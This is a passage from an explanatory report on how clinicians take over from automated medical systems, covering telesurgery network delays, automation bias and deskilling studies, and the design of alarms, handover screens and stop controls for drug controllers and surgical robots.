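| Huser and colleagues, cardiac arrest | Arrest to stable circulation | 417 s | 224 s |
| Ballas and colleagues, torn vessel | Recognition to opening the abdomen | 139 s | 89 s |
| Bludevich and colleagues, cut lung artery | Decision to surgeon at the table | 132 s | 132 s |

### When the surgeon is in another city

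In telesurgery, video takes time to reach the surgeon, and commands take time to reach the robot. The designer adds this round-trip delay to the time needed to take over, along with the time for compressing and decompressing the video.

A good network connection adds very little delay. *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomised trial of telesurgery, in which surgeons in China operated on the prostate or kidney from 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres away. The average round-trip delay was between 20 and 48 milliseconds, depending on the route. An instrument moving at 10 millimetres per second travels about half a millimetre in 48 milliseconds.

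Delay causes more trouble when the surgeon is operating, because the surgeon guides every movement by eye. *Effects of communication delay in the dual cockpit remote robotic surgery system* (2023) found that remote surgeons had difficulty operating once the delay reached 150 milliseconds, although they could still guide a local surgeon at 200. The Japan Surgical Society's stricter guidelines, *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition* (Mori, Hirano and colleagues, 2026), allow telesurgery to add at most 100 milliseconds of delay, including video processing.

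Some surgeons have operated with delays well beyond that limit. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* (2025) reports four operations between Asia and the Middle East with an average delay of 164 milliseconds. The delay affected no step of any procedure, and the local surgeon never had to take over. But four operations without a crisis are weak evidence that such a delay is safe. A surgeon can compensate for delay by moving more slowly, which is much harder when a vessel is bleeding.

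Losing the connection altogether is far more serious. *Feasibility and safety of remote robotic hepatectomy* (2025) describes liver operations over a distance of 1,200 kilometres, one of which stopped for about three minutes when a network cable came loose. The patient was not harmed, but a patient bleeding uncontrollably at 500 millilitres a minute would lose 1.5 litres of blood in that time.

A similar fault led to a real takeover in São Paulo. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) reports five operations in which the surgeon and patient were about five kilometres apart. Near the end of a prostate removal, a cable came loose at the patient's hospital and the remote surgeon lost control of the robot. The surgeon at the bedside took over and completed the last ten minutes or so of the operation without complications.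 This figure does not measure how long the takeover took.

A second communication line protects against only some of these failures. In *Construction of redundant communications to enhance safety against communication interruptions* (2023), researchers connected two hospitals by a main line and a backup, then repeatedly cut and restored one or the other while surgeons operated on pigs. The system switched lines 175 times in 16 operations, and none of the 15 abnormalities the surgeons noticed coincided with a switch. This is strong evidence that a backup line can cover a long-distance failure. A backup line would not have helped in São Paulo, where the long-distance network kept working and the fault was in the cabling next to the patient.

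The final backup therefore has to be a surgeon in the same building as the patient. Wang and colleagues put a second console in the patient's operating theatre so that a local surgeon could continue with the same robot. They describe the switch as rapid but don't give a time. None of the 32 telesurgery patients needed the switch, though that result is compatible with a switch rate of up to about 9 percent. In *Pioneering telesurgery in gynecology* (2025), the team also kept a second console active throughout a hysterectomy and did not use it.

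Japan requires local backup for telesurgery. A remote surgeon may operate the robot only if the local surgeon can finish the operation without help, and the hospital must have the staff and equipment to complete it by keyhole or open surgery. The console must be able to pass control between the two surgeons and record each change. Japan has not approved telesurgery without a surgeon at the patient's hospital. Mori and colleagues set a limit in milliseconds for the network delay but no time limit for switching control, which could take far longer.

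Hospitals also have to decide where the backup surgeon waits. A surgeon scrubbed at the table can reach the patient at once but has to leave the sterile area to sit at the console. A surgeon at the console can take the controls quickly but has to scrub before touching the patient. In Bludevich's simulations, this took chest surgeons 90 to 193 seconds, including the walk. For both kinds of takeover to be fast, a hospital needs one surgeon at the console and another at the table.

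### Taking over from a robot that operates by itself

The experiments with autonomous surgical robots described earlier don't give a takeover time. Someone may have timed surgeons in this position elsewhere, but the closest figure in the studies above comes from drivers at a da Vinci console. Nagy and Haidegger add that the robot's own reaction time becomes important, if not crucial, from level 3 upwards, and the surgeon's response time is added to it.

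The undocking times should apply fairly well to an autonomous robot of the same design, because staff would detach its arms in the same way. The time before undocking is harder to predict, because a surgeon who has only been supervising may first have to work out which arm is controlling the bleeding.

A supervising surgeon does not have to sit at a console, so they could stand scrubbed at the table and avoid most of the delay in reaching the patient. But they would then be slower to take the controls if the robot stopped with a needle halfway through a stitch, unless the robot also had controls they could use from the table.

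## Why supervising clinicians miss errors or take over badly

A clinician can respond in time and still do the wrong thing. In the driving experiment at the da Vinci console, many drivers seem to have reacted soon enough and then steered into the kerb. A clinician supervising a machine may have lost track of the patient's condition, may trust the machine because it is usually right, and may be out of practice at the task it has taken over.

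### The rare, hard cases

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, yet leave people the parts they can't work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a well-motivated person cannot watch a display closely for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Taking over demands more skill than ordinary manual work because something has already gone wrong, but the operator has had little chance to practise.

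She also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automatic plant had learned to run it by hand, but that their successors would not have. The same could happen in intensive care. A nurse who supervises a norepinephrine controller today has probably adjusted the drug by hand for years. A nurse who trains on a unit full of controllers would adjust it by hand mainly when a controller had failed or reached its limit, often in the patients whose blood pressure is hardest to manage.

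Automatic control can also hide a problem until it is severe. Suppose the patient on norepinephrine starts to bleed internally. The controller raises the dose whenever the pressure falls, so the pressure hardly moves. Under the simple formula given earlier, when the pressure is 5 percent below target, at about 62 mmHg instead of 65, the pump is already running at 45 millilitres per hour instead of 30. A nurse adjusting the drug by hand would know that they had raised the dose by half, but a nurse who only glances at the pressure sees a stable patient until the pump reaches its maximum, and then takes over when the patient has already lost a lot of blood.

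Bainbridge based her argument on industrial experience. Experiments on clinicians most strongly support her claims about misplaced trust, and give the weakest support to those about loss of skill.

### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Unlike alarm fatigue, it develops when the machine is nearly always right. A clinician with this bias may act on wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

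Morais, Godbole and colleagues tested the first kind of error in an experiment published in *Surgical Endoscopy* in 2026. They showed 19 surgeons 20 still images from robotic gallbladder removals, with overlays suggesting where to cut. The overlays were mock-ups, not the output of a working AI. According to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a newsletter summary, the surgeons accepted 43 of 71 incorrect suggestions (60.6 percent) and 76.9 percent of the correct ones. The small gap between those rates is as worrying as the first figure, because it means the surgeons could barely tell good suggestions from bad.

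The experiment can't show how often this would happen in an operation, where surgeons can move the camera and pull on the tissue to see what lies behind it. They can't do that with a still image. Some surgeons might also have chosen the same wrong place without any overlay, and the summary gives no figure for unaided choices. On the other hand, the reported rates imply that about three in ten suggestions were wrong. A commercial product would presumably err less often, so surgeons would have less reason to check it.

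Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with a deliberately wrong AI rating. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. People may defer to human advice in the same way, as the paper also cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice lowered accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a person.

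Radiologists also miss more cancers when the software marks nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers found a median of 71 percent of cancers without help, but only 39 percent when the AI had missed them. They also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, counts 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms among the test's 60 mammograms, far more AI errors than ordinary screening would contain. Even so, this result is the closest parallel to the frozen pressure sensor, where a nurse who sees a plausible number and hears no alarm has no prompt to look further.

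Checking also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's labels and were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work. Accepting the number on a pressure monitor takes no time, while checking it with an arm cuff takes about a minute and on most nights would reveal no error.

Clinicians may keep trusting an AI even after seeing it fail. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked doctors to judge a treatment for a fictitious disease after an AI had wrongly sorted the patients by how well they would respond. The doctors still tended to trust the AI when the patients' results contradicted it, according to a summary by DHInsights. Explaining the AI's reasoning may not help much. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging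 bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians who received biased AI predictions were right 61.7 percent of the time without explanations and 63.9 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What time pressure changes

Clinicians usually take over in a hurry, so it matters whether time pressure makes them trust the AI more. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 pathology experts, most of them pathologists with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with predictions from a real AI that was highly accurate on about half the images. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

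The researchers counted a case of automation bias when an expert had been right alone, but the AI and the expert's second answer were both wrong. An answer was wrong if it fell on the wrong side of 25 percent, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of genetic test. Automation bias occurred in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, and the number of cases was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 each.

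The countdown did make the experts move further towards the AI's number. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its answer, they averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. In the cases of automation bias, their average error also grew from 19 to 28 percentage points, though with only 19 cases in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

The surgeons' 61 percent and the pathologists' 7 percent are compatible because the first is a share of the wrong suggestions and the second is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. Some of the 7 percent may be ordinary inconsistency, since people who repeat an estimate after two weeks often give a different answer even without AI.

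The same experiment provides some of the best evidence that AI can help people under pressure. Working alone, the experts had an average error of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With AI, the errors were 11.7 and 12.2, so the experts did better with AI and a countdown than with neither. Some of this gain may come from practice, because everyone saw the same images a second time. The AI also moved more answers to the wrong side of the 25 percent line (38) than to the right side (29), so the smaller average error didn't produce better decisions at the line, which is the point that matters for treatment.

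A countdown is mild pressure compared with an alarm beside a deteriorating patient. Rosbach and colleagues cite some studies in which people relied more on automation when hurried, and others in which they relied on it less. Designers therefore can't assume that time pressure will make a nurse rely on the machine either more or less.

### Whether skill fades

The main evidence on loss of skill in medicine comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000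 colonoscopies. The share of examinations without AI that found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the screen while the AI was on. But their own study was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have had less time for each patient, and the patients may have differed.

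Another of the study's results counts against a simple loss of skill. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with the AI switched on, below the 28.4 percent they found before they had any AI. If the software helps, as most trials suggest, something else probably lowered detection in those months. Budzyń and colleagues conclude instead that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance AI had already weakened.

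The fall was also uneven. The five women doctors' rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Unusually high scores in one period are often followed by scores closer to average, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain the large falls at the two best centres. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per examination did not change.

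In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but object to calling it a loss of skill. They think doctors may have moved their attention from spotting growths to other work, such as exposing more of the bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities needed when the AI is absent or wrong. This is a fair defence of routine use, but takeovers remain a concern because they require the skill that the clinician has stopped using.

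A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

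| Doctors | Before AI | AI switched on | AI switched off on some days | After AI's removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not measured |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

None of the changes after the AI's removal was statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. But the result for experienced doctors is still compatible with a fall of about five percentage points. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could hide a loss.

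Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any harm may fade once people know they are working without it. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to takeovers, because a clinician who takes over from a machine has usually been relying on it until that moment.

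*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only one study, the Polish one. Neither colonoscopy study involved a machine that acts by itself, and the doctors kept practising everything except spotting polyps unaided. A controller that adjusts a drug all night takes over the whole task, so the loss of skill could be greater.

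### When the machine was right

A clinician can also do harm by distrusting a machine that is working correctly. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial with 795 patients, doctors found adenomas in 59.1 percent of examinations with AI and 46.6 percent without it. Automatic blood pressure control also did better than manual adjustment in the trials described earlier, so a nurse who switches off a working controller gives up that advantage.

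A well-known case of a fatal override occurred in July 2002, when two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. The collision-avoidance system in one cockpit issued an instruction to climb, but an air traffic controller told the crew to descend, and they followed the controller. The other aircraft's system issued an instruction to descend, and its crew obeyed. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. The two systems had coordinated their instructions, so overriding one made the other's instruction dangerous. A nurse who changes one drug by hand while an automated controller is still adjusting a second could create a similar conflict.

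At home, someone with an automatic insulin pump may see a high glucose reading after a meal and inject an extra dose. If the pump has already delivered extra insulin, the two doses act together, and glucose may fall dangerously low in the night.

The share of overrides that are correct depends on how often the AI is wrong. If an AI erred in 5 percent of its suggestions, and surgeons accepted and rejected them at the rates in the gallbladder experiment, then out of 1,000 suggestions they would reject about 219 of the 950 correct ones and 20 of the 50 incorrect ones. About eleven of every twelve rejections would be mistakes. The rejections would still do more good than harm if following a wrong suggestion caused over 11 times as much damage as rejecting a right one. That may be true of a cut near the main bile duct, where a needless rejection adds a few minutes of dissection. It is less likely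 to be true of a drug that keeps a patient's blood pressure up, because wrongly stopping it can be as dangerous as wrongly continuing it.

Outside medicine, people seem to distrust AI too much more often than they trust it too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US military cadets with the general public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Clinicians may behave differently, and AI may help less experienced clinicians but hinder more experienced ones. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* tested whether coloured overlays help surgeons spot injuries on video. For one injury, less qualified surgeons did better with the overlay, but among those with an advanced qualification, 70.4 percent recognised the injury with the overlay, compared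 with 84.6 percent without it. The drop among the more qualified surgeons could be due to chance. If it is real, the overlay may have distracted surgeons who already knew where to look.

### Practice, manual work and surprise drills

Rehearsal clearly improves the response to a known emergency. The Dresden teams were still faster months after their training, and trained teams missed fewer critical steps in the simulated lung operations. But these teams could see a stopped heart or a cut artery and didn't have to work out that a machine was wrong, so the results support drills for undocking a robot more than drills for noticing a frozen sensor.

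Predictable drills may also make staff look readier than they are. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies they regularly practised. The pilots responded well when each emergency came in the usual way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied much more between pilots when it came unexpectedly. This is a good reason to include surprise in drills, although the experiment did not test whether surprise drills improve responses to real emergencies.

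Drills in which the machine makes a mistake address automation bias more directly. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008). Their volunteers supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system using an automatic diagnostic aid. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could be wrong. The training reduced the problem but did not remove it, and a laboratory session cannot show whether the effect would last through months of faultless operation on a ward.

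The case for periodic manual work is weaker than its popularity suggests. Two letters, one from van de Sande's group and one from Levartovsky and Kopylov, recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off, but neither reports a test of them. The Polish doctors were in effect already having such sessions, because the centres switched the software on or off by date. They did 648 of their 1,382 examinations in the second period without AI, yet their unaided detection was still lower than in the first period. If the fall was a real loss of skill, working by hand nearly half the time did not prevent it, and if it was not, the study gives no evidence that the sessions are needed. Deliberate practice with feedback on missed growths might work better than turning the software off.

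What people practise matters as well as how often. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even though they seldom did so. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Skills in intensive care probably fade just as unevenly. Changing a pump's rate takes a few seconds and is hard to forget, but recognising a false pressure reading takes judgement, so practising only how to set pumps by hand would train the wrong skill.

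Manual work on real patients can also make their care worse. In the trials of blood-pressure controllers, automatic control kept pressure in range for 34 percentage points more of the time than manual control. With that difference, a unit that adjusted the drug by hand on one shift in ten would lose about 3.4 points of time in range on average, all of it among patients treated on those shifts. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, with simulator practice where that was impossible. Simulator practice doesn't put patients at risk, but instructors can only rehearse faults that somebody has already thought of.

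## Designing the alarm, the handover and the stop control

Training helps only if the alarm reaches the right person in time and the controls do what that person expects, and both depend on the designer. Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover parts of this work: IEC 60601-1-8 for medical alarms and IEC 60601-1-10 for closed-loop controllers. According to IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2008), the controller standard also applies to controllers that use neural networks. The alarm standard does not specify which devices need an alarm or what should set it off, leaving much to the manufacturer (IEC, *Medical electrical equipment*, 2020).

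### When to warn

An alarm can sound when a measurement crosses a limit, or earlier, when software predicts that it will. An early warning gives the clinician more time but produces more false alarms, because longer-range forecasts are less accurate.

Suppose the norepinephrine controller predicts blood pressure with the formula

forecast = current pressure + rate of change × minutes ahead,

and sounds an alarm if the forecast is below 55 mmHg. The patient's pressure is actually steady at 65, but noise in the signal gives the measured rate of change a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 mmHg per minute. A forecast five minutes ahead is then typically off by 5 mmHg, and one ten minutes ahead by 10. If the errors follow a bell curve, the five-minute forecast wrongly drops below 55 about 2.3 percent of the time, and the ten-minute forecast about 16 percent. The table assumes 60 independent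 forecasts a night, a real fall in pressure on one night in ten, and an alarm that catches every real fall.

| Warning time | False alarms per night | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Almost none | Nearly all |
| 5 minutes | 1.4 | About 1 in 15 |
| 10 minutes | 9.5 | About 1 in 100 |

Lengthening the warning from five minutes to ten produces seven times as many false alarms. Yet five minutes is too short if the nurse has to come from elsewhere, since correcting a norepinephrine infusion then takes about 8 to 10 minutes by the earlier estimate. With the ten-minute warning, a nurse who had two such patients and spent two minutes on each false alarm would lose almost 40 minutes a night. Staff may well switch the alarm off, since false alarms are the leading reason for disabling alarms, according to IEC.

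If the designer can halve the error in the rate of change, a ten-minute warning produces no more false alarms than the five-minute one did. Averaging the signal over a longer period reduces the error, but it also delays the detection of a sudden fall. The dose sometimes gives an earlier sign than the pressure, so an alarm for a rising dose could reveal the internal bleeding described earlier while the pressure still looks normal.

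No medical study appears to have varied the warning time before a takeover, so the evidence comes from driving. *Take Over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared warnings of five and seven seconds in a driving simulator. Drivers who had five seconds reacted sooner but generally handled the takeover worse. *Westdrive X LoopAR* (Nezami, Wächter and colleagues, 2021) summarises other driving studies, in which people often reacted too slowly when a crash was less than four seconds away. After long automated drives, some reacted hectically, but no faster or more safely. These figures don't transfer to a hospital ward, but they are a reason not to judge an alarm by takeover time alone, because a fast reaction may only mean that the warning came late.

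### How urgent to make it

The alarm standard bases an alarm's priority on how serious the harm would be if nobody responded, and how quickly it would begin.

| Harm if nobody responds | Immediate onset | Prompt onset | Delayed onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low or no alarm |

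*Design of a novel multifunction decision support/alerting system for in-patient acute care* describes software that uses these categories and gives their definitions. A person usually has enough time to correct a problem with prompt onset, but not one with immediate onset. The standard therefore gives its highest priority to some alarms that people usually cannot answer in time.

Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2*, a copy of the standard's guidance, calls automatic protection "highly desirable, if not essential" where harm develops too fast for anyone to respond. But it also says that immediate problems cause injury within seconds to several minutes, and a team already in the room can often act within several minutes. A designer who classes a problem as immediate or prompt therefore still has to work out the time budget.

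The frozen pressure sensor shows why the same fault may need different priorities on different devices. On an ordinary monitor, a lost signal does no harm by itself, and the Swedish emergency departments gave such technical faults the lowest priority. When the signal controls a pump, a frozen reading can drive the dose to its maximum, which could kill the patient within minutes. According to the table, this alarm should have high priority, but medium may be enough if the fallback mode can keep the dose safe for long enough.

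An alarm's priority also indicates how staff should treat their other work. Under an IEC (2020) amendment to the alarm standard, a high-priority alarm calls for interrupting current work, a medium-priority one for re-planning it, and a low-priority one for planning future work. A designer can use these levels to warn in two steps. A quiet notice ten minutes before a predicted fall would let the nurse put off starting a long task, and an urgent alarm would follow only if the forecast got worse. The nurse would still receive more than nine needless notices a night, but would only have to glance at each one instead of walking over to check.

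Medical alarms have traditionally used tones that staff must learn. *Re-Sounding Alarms* explains that the amended standard adds sounds that resemble what they stand for, with one note for low urgency, three for medium and ten for high. *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* found that these sounds worked better than tones in simulated care. It also reports evidence that spoken warnings can work better still, but says they would comply with the standard only if the manufacturer showed that they outperformed the specified sounds. The amendment seems less strict, since it accepts spoken alarms that the manufacturer has validated, for instance by testing them with clinicians. For a rare event such as a controller handing back control, a short spoken message may be the best choice, because staff may not remember the meaning of a special sound they seldom hear.

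### Whom to warn, and what to do if nobody answers

When an alarm is sent to a nurse's handset, the designer needs a way to confirm that it arrived. The standard calls a system that confirms each step of the delivery a distributed alarm system. If a link fails, the system must raise a technical alarm on every relevant device. A one-way pager can't confirm delivery, so it must carry a warning not to rely on it for alarms. A takeover request should therefore never depend on such a pager alone.

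Manufacturers must also state in the instructions how long an alarm may take to arrive, and the designer can put that figure into the time budget. Confirming delivery is harder when the monitor, pump and handset come from different manufacturers. *Integrating machine-readable user interface requirements into open networked operating rooms* describes a standard for exchanging alarms between such devices, but the standard was still a proposal when the paper appeared.

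An alarm can sound and still get no response. *Evaluation of the Characteristics and Machine Learning-Based Identification Accuracy* cites a 2017 survey of incidents and near misses involving alarm problems, in which the alarm had sounded in about 40 percent of cases. The IEC amendment describes a system that lets the nurse accept or reject responsibility for an alarm on the handset. A rejection can send the alarm to somebody else. If the nurse does neither within a set period, the system registers that nobody is responding, which the designer can use to trigger the next call.

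The amendment does not say how long that period should be, so it has to come from the time budget. Suppose the system calls three people in turn, gives each 30 seconds, and each has a 60 percent chance of accepting. The chance that somebody accepts is

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936,

or about 94 percent, but the third person doesn't hear the alarm until a minute after it started. Calling all three at once would save that minute. However, each might then assume that one of the others was going, as some of the Swedish staff did. It is better to call one named person first if there is time, and everyone at once if there isn't.

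The 94 percent figure also depends on the three people being busy at different times. During a resuscitation they may all be at the same bed, so the last call should go to someone outside the unit.

A nurse who accepts an alarm may still fail to arrive. The standard lets acceptance silence the alarm, so if the nurse is called to another emergency on the way, the patient may be left unattended with no alarm sounding. The nurse must be able to withdraw the acceptance, but may forget to do so in an emergency. A second timer would solve this by starting when the nurse accepts and sounding the alarm again if nobody uses the machine's controls before it runs out.

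### What the clinician should see

The controller standard, as amended by IEC (2020), requires the device to give the clinician access to the current values of the target, the controller's output, the variable it controls and any other patient measurement it uses. For the norepinephrine controller, these would include the target pressure, the pump's rate and the measured pressure.

These values describe the present, but a nurse who has just arrived also needs to know what led up to it and what to do next. With a frozen sensor, a handover screen might contain four lines:

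| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Current state | Pump at 45 ml/h. Last reliable pressure 62 mmHg, 40 seconds ago. Target 65. |
| Recent machine actions | Rate raised from 30 to 45 ml/h in the last 20 minutes. |
| Reason for the handover | Pressure signal has stopped changing. |
| Next decision | Check pressure with an arm cuff, then set a rate. |

The age of the reading matters most, because a frozen number looks like a live one. Felippe and colleagues want all the devices in the loop to synchronise their time stamps, since otherwise the screen might show an old reading as new. The system's recent actions can reveal a problem, such as bleeding, that automatic control has hidden.

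The reason should give the machine's measurement, such as "Pressure signal has stopped changing", rather than a diagnosis that may be wrong, such as "sensor fault". The experiments on automation bias showed that clinicians often accept a machine's wrong suggestion, and a nurse in a hurry might replace the sensor without checking the patient. The last line should therefore list a check before any change of treatment.

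The screen also has to be short. The four lines above contain about seven facts, roughly as many as anaesthesia staff took in within ten seconds in the monitor experiment described earlier, so a page of graphs would probably delay the nurse more than it helped.

The controller standard also requires a log of the same values. Alarm logs are optional, but any that a manufacturer provides should record when staff accept or reject an alarm. Together, the logs could show when the alarm sounded, when the nurse accepted it and when the nurse first changed the rate. Hospitals could then collect the takeover times that are still missing for automatic drug controllers.

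### How control changes hands

The simplest handover transfers all control at once. In the driving experiment at the da Vinci console, the car gave up control as soon as the alarm sounded. This method suits a surgeon who is already watching with both hands on the controls. If the clinician is looking elsewhere, nobody is in control until they respond.

A machine can also hand over one function at a time. If a surgical robot detects bleeding, it might keep one arm pressed against the vessel while the surgeon takes over the camera and the other instruments. The surgeon then has less to do, and the pressure on the vessel never stops. But the surgeon has to know which arm the software still controls, and the surgeon and the software must not work against each other. A partial handover is riskier with drugs, because manual changes to one drug can conflict with automatic changes to another.

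The third option is to wait for confirmation. Pilots do this when they exchange control of an aircraft. The pilot handing over says that the other has the controls, the other confirms it, and the first repeats it. A pump could likewise stay in its fallback mode until the nurse pressed a button to take control. This avoids a period with nobody in charge, but only if the fallback mode is safe for as long as the nurse might take to respond. The screen should show the change only after the pump has confirmed it, because a command sent over a broken link has no effect.

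Confirmation makes sense when the machine starts the handover, but not when the clinician does. Nagy and Haidegger want a surgical robot to hand over control safely and with as little delay as possible when the surgeon demands it. A surgeon who sees the robot about to cut a vessel should not have to answer a question on a screen first. Taking control should therefore require one action. Giving it back should require two, because doing so by mistake can leave a patient without supervision.

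### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a person is mistaken about who or what is in control. It is most dangerous when neither the person nor the machine is in control. Suppose a nurse pauses the norepinephrine controller to draw blood from the arterial catheter, then goes to another patient, assuming that automatic control has resumed. If the controller has to be restarted manually, neither the nurse nor the controller is adjusting the dose.

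The controller that Sriram and colleagues tested on pigs updates the infusion every five seconds. If a controller like this stayed on after a nurse changed the rate by hand, it would replace the nurse's setting within five seconds, perhaps after the nurse had turned away. A manual change should therefore always end automatic control, and a light on the pump itself should show which mode is active.

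A driving study, *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance* (el Jouhri, el Sharkawy and colleagues, 2023), found a subtler form of confusion. In the experiment, 45 people played a phone game while a simulated car drove itself. Four times in half an hour, a sound signalled them to take over and brake. Two of the three groups also saw red or blue lights and a screen with the word "Brake". If the car came within two seconds of a collision, the automation braked.

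The automation had to step in during most takeovers. Drivers completed 7.5 percent of takeovers without its help when they had the sound alone, 26 percent with red lights and 11 percent with blue, though these differences could be due to chance. Yet most drivers thought they had handled the takeovers themselves, and the researchers discovered the mistake only when they analysed the data. Trust in the automation rose in all three groups.

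The paper does not count how many people were mistaken, and none of its published questions asked who had stopped the car, so "most" is more an impression than a measurement. The participants were also all between 18 and 28. The finding still matters for medicine because a machine that corrects a failed takeover without alerting anyone can lead both the clinician and the hospital to believe that the takeover works. A nurse might lower the norepinephrine rate too little and see the pressure settle because the controller had corrected the rate. If the controller were off the next time, the same small change would not be enough.

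In the study, the confusion was greatest in the group that had only the sound. In the other groups, the lights went out when the automation took control again, which made the change easier to notice. A medical controller could likewise show a message such as "Automatic correction made at 03:12" whenever it steps in, and record the event so that nobody counts it as a successful takeover.

### The stop control

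A stop control should be within reach of whoever is likely to see the harm first. In robotic surgery this may be the surgeon at the console or the assistant beside the patient, so each needs one. In telesurgery, the staff with the patient need their own stop control in case the network fails. A drug pump should have a physical stop button, because a nurse may have to search for a command in a screen menu.

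Protecting the stop button from accidental use makes it slower to press in an emergency. Suppose a hinged cover adds half a second. In the earlier example, the robot's instrument would reach the blood vessel in that time, so the robot's button should not have a cover. For a pump whose drug takes minutes to work, half a second makes no difference and an accidental stop could be dangerous, so the pump's button should have one.

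A pedal that the surgeon must hold down to keep a robot running is often better than a stop button, because the surgeon can stop the robot by lifting a foot and doesn't have to find the button. But a startled person may press harder instead of letting go. Some industrial robots therefore have a switch that lets the robot move only while it is held in its middle position, so either releasing it or squeezing it hard stops the robot.

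"Stop" can mean several things, some of which may harm the patient. If a nurse presses stop on a norepinephrine pump because the controller is behaving strangely, the button might end the automatic adjustments or cut off the drug. Sriram and colleagues give norepinephrine a half-life of about 2.4 minutes, so less than a quarter of the drug in the blood would remain five minutes after the infusion stopped. A patient who depends on it could go into shock while the nurse was still looking for the fault. The two functions need separate buttons, each labelled with what it does.

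| Button | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| "Manual dosing" on a drug pump | Automatic changes to the rate | The infusion, at its present rate |
| "Stop drug" on a drug pump | The infusion | Pressure monitoring and alarms |
| "Freeze" on a surgical robot | Arm movement and cutting current | The picture, the gas supply and the grip on tissue |

"Manual dosing" is safe only if the current rate is safe. If the sensor has been frozen for a long time, the rate may already be far too high, so the screen should prompt the nurse to check it as soon as automatic control ends.

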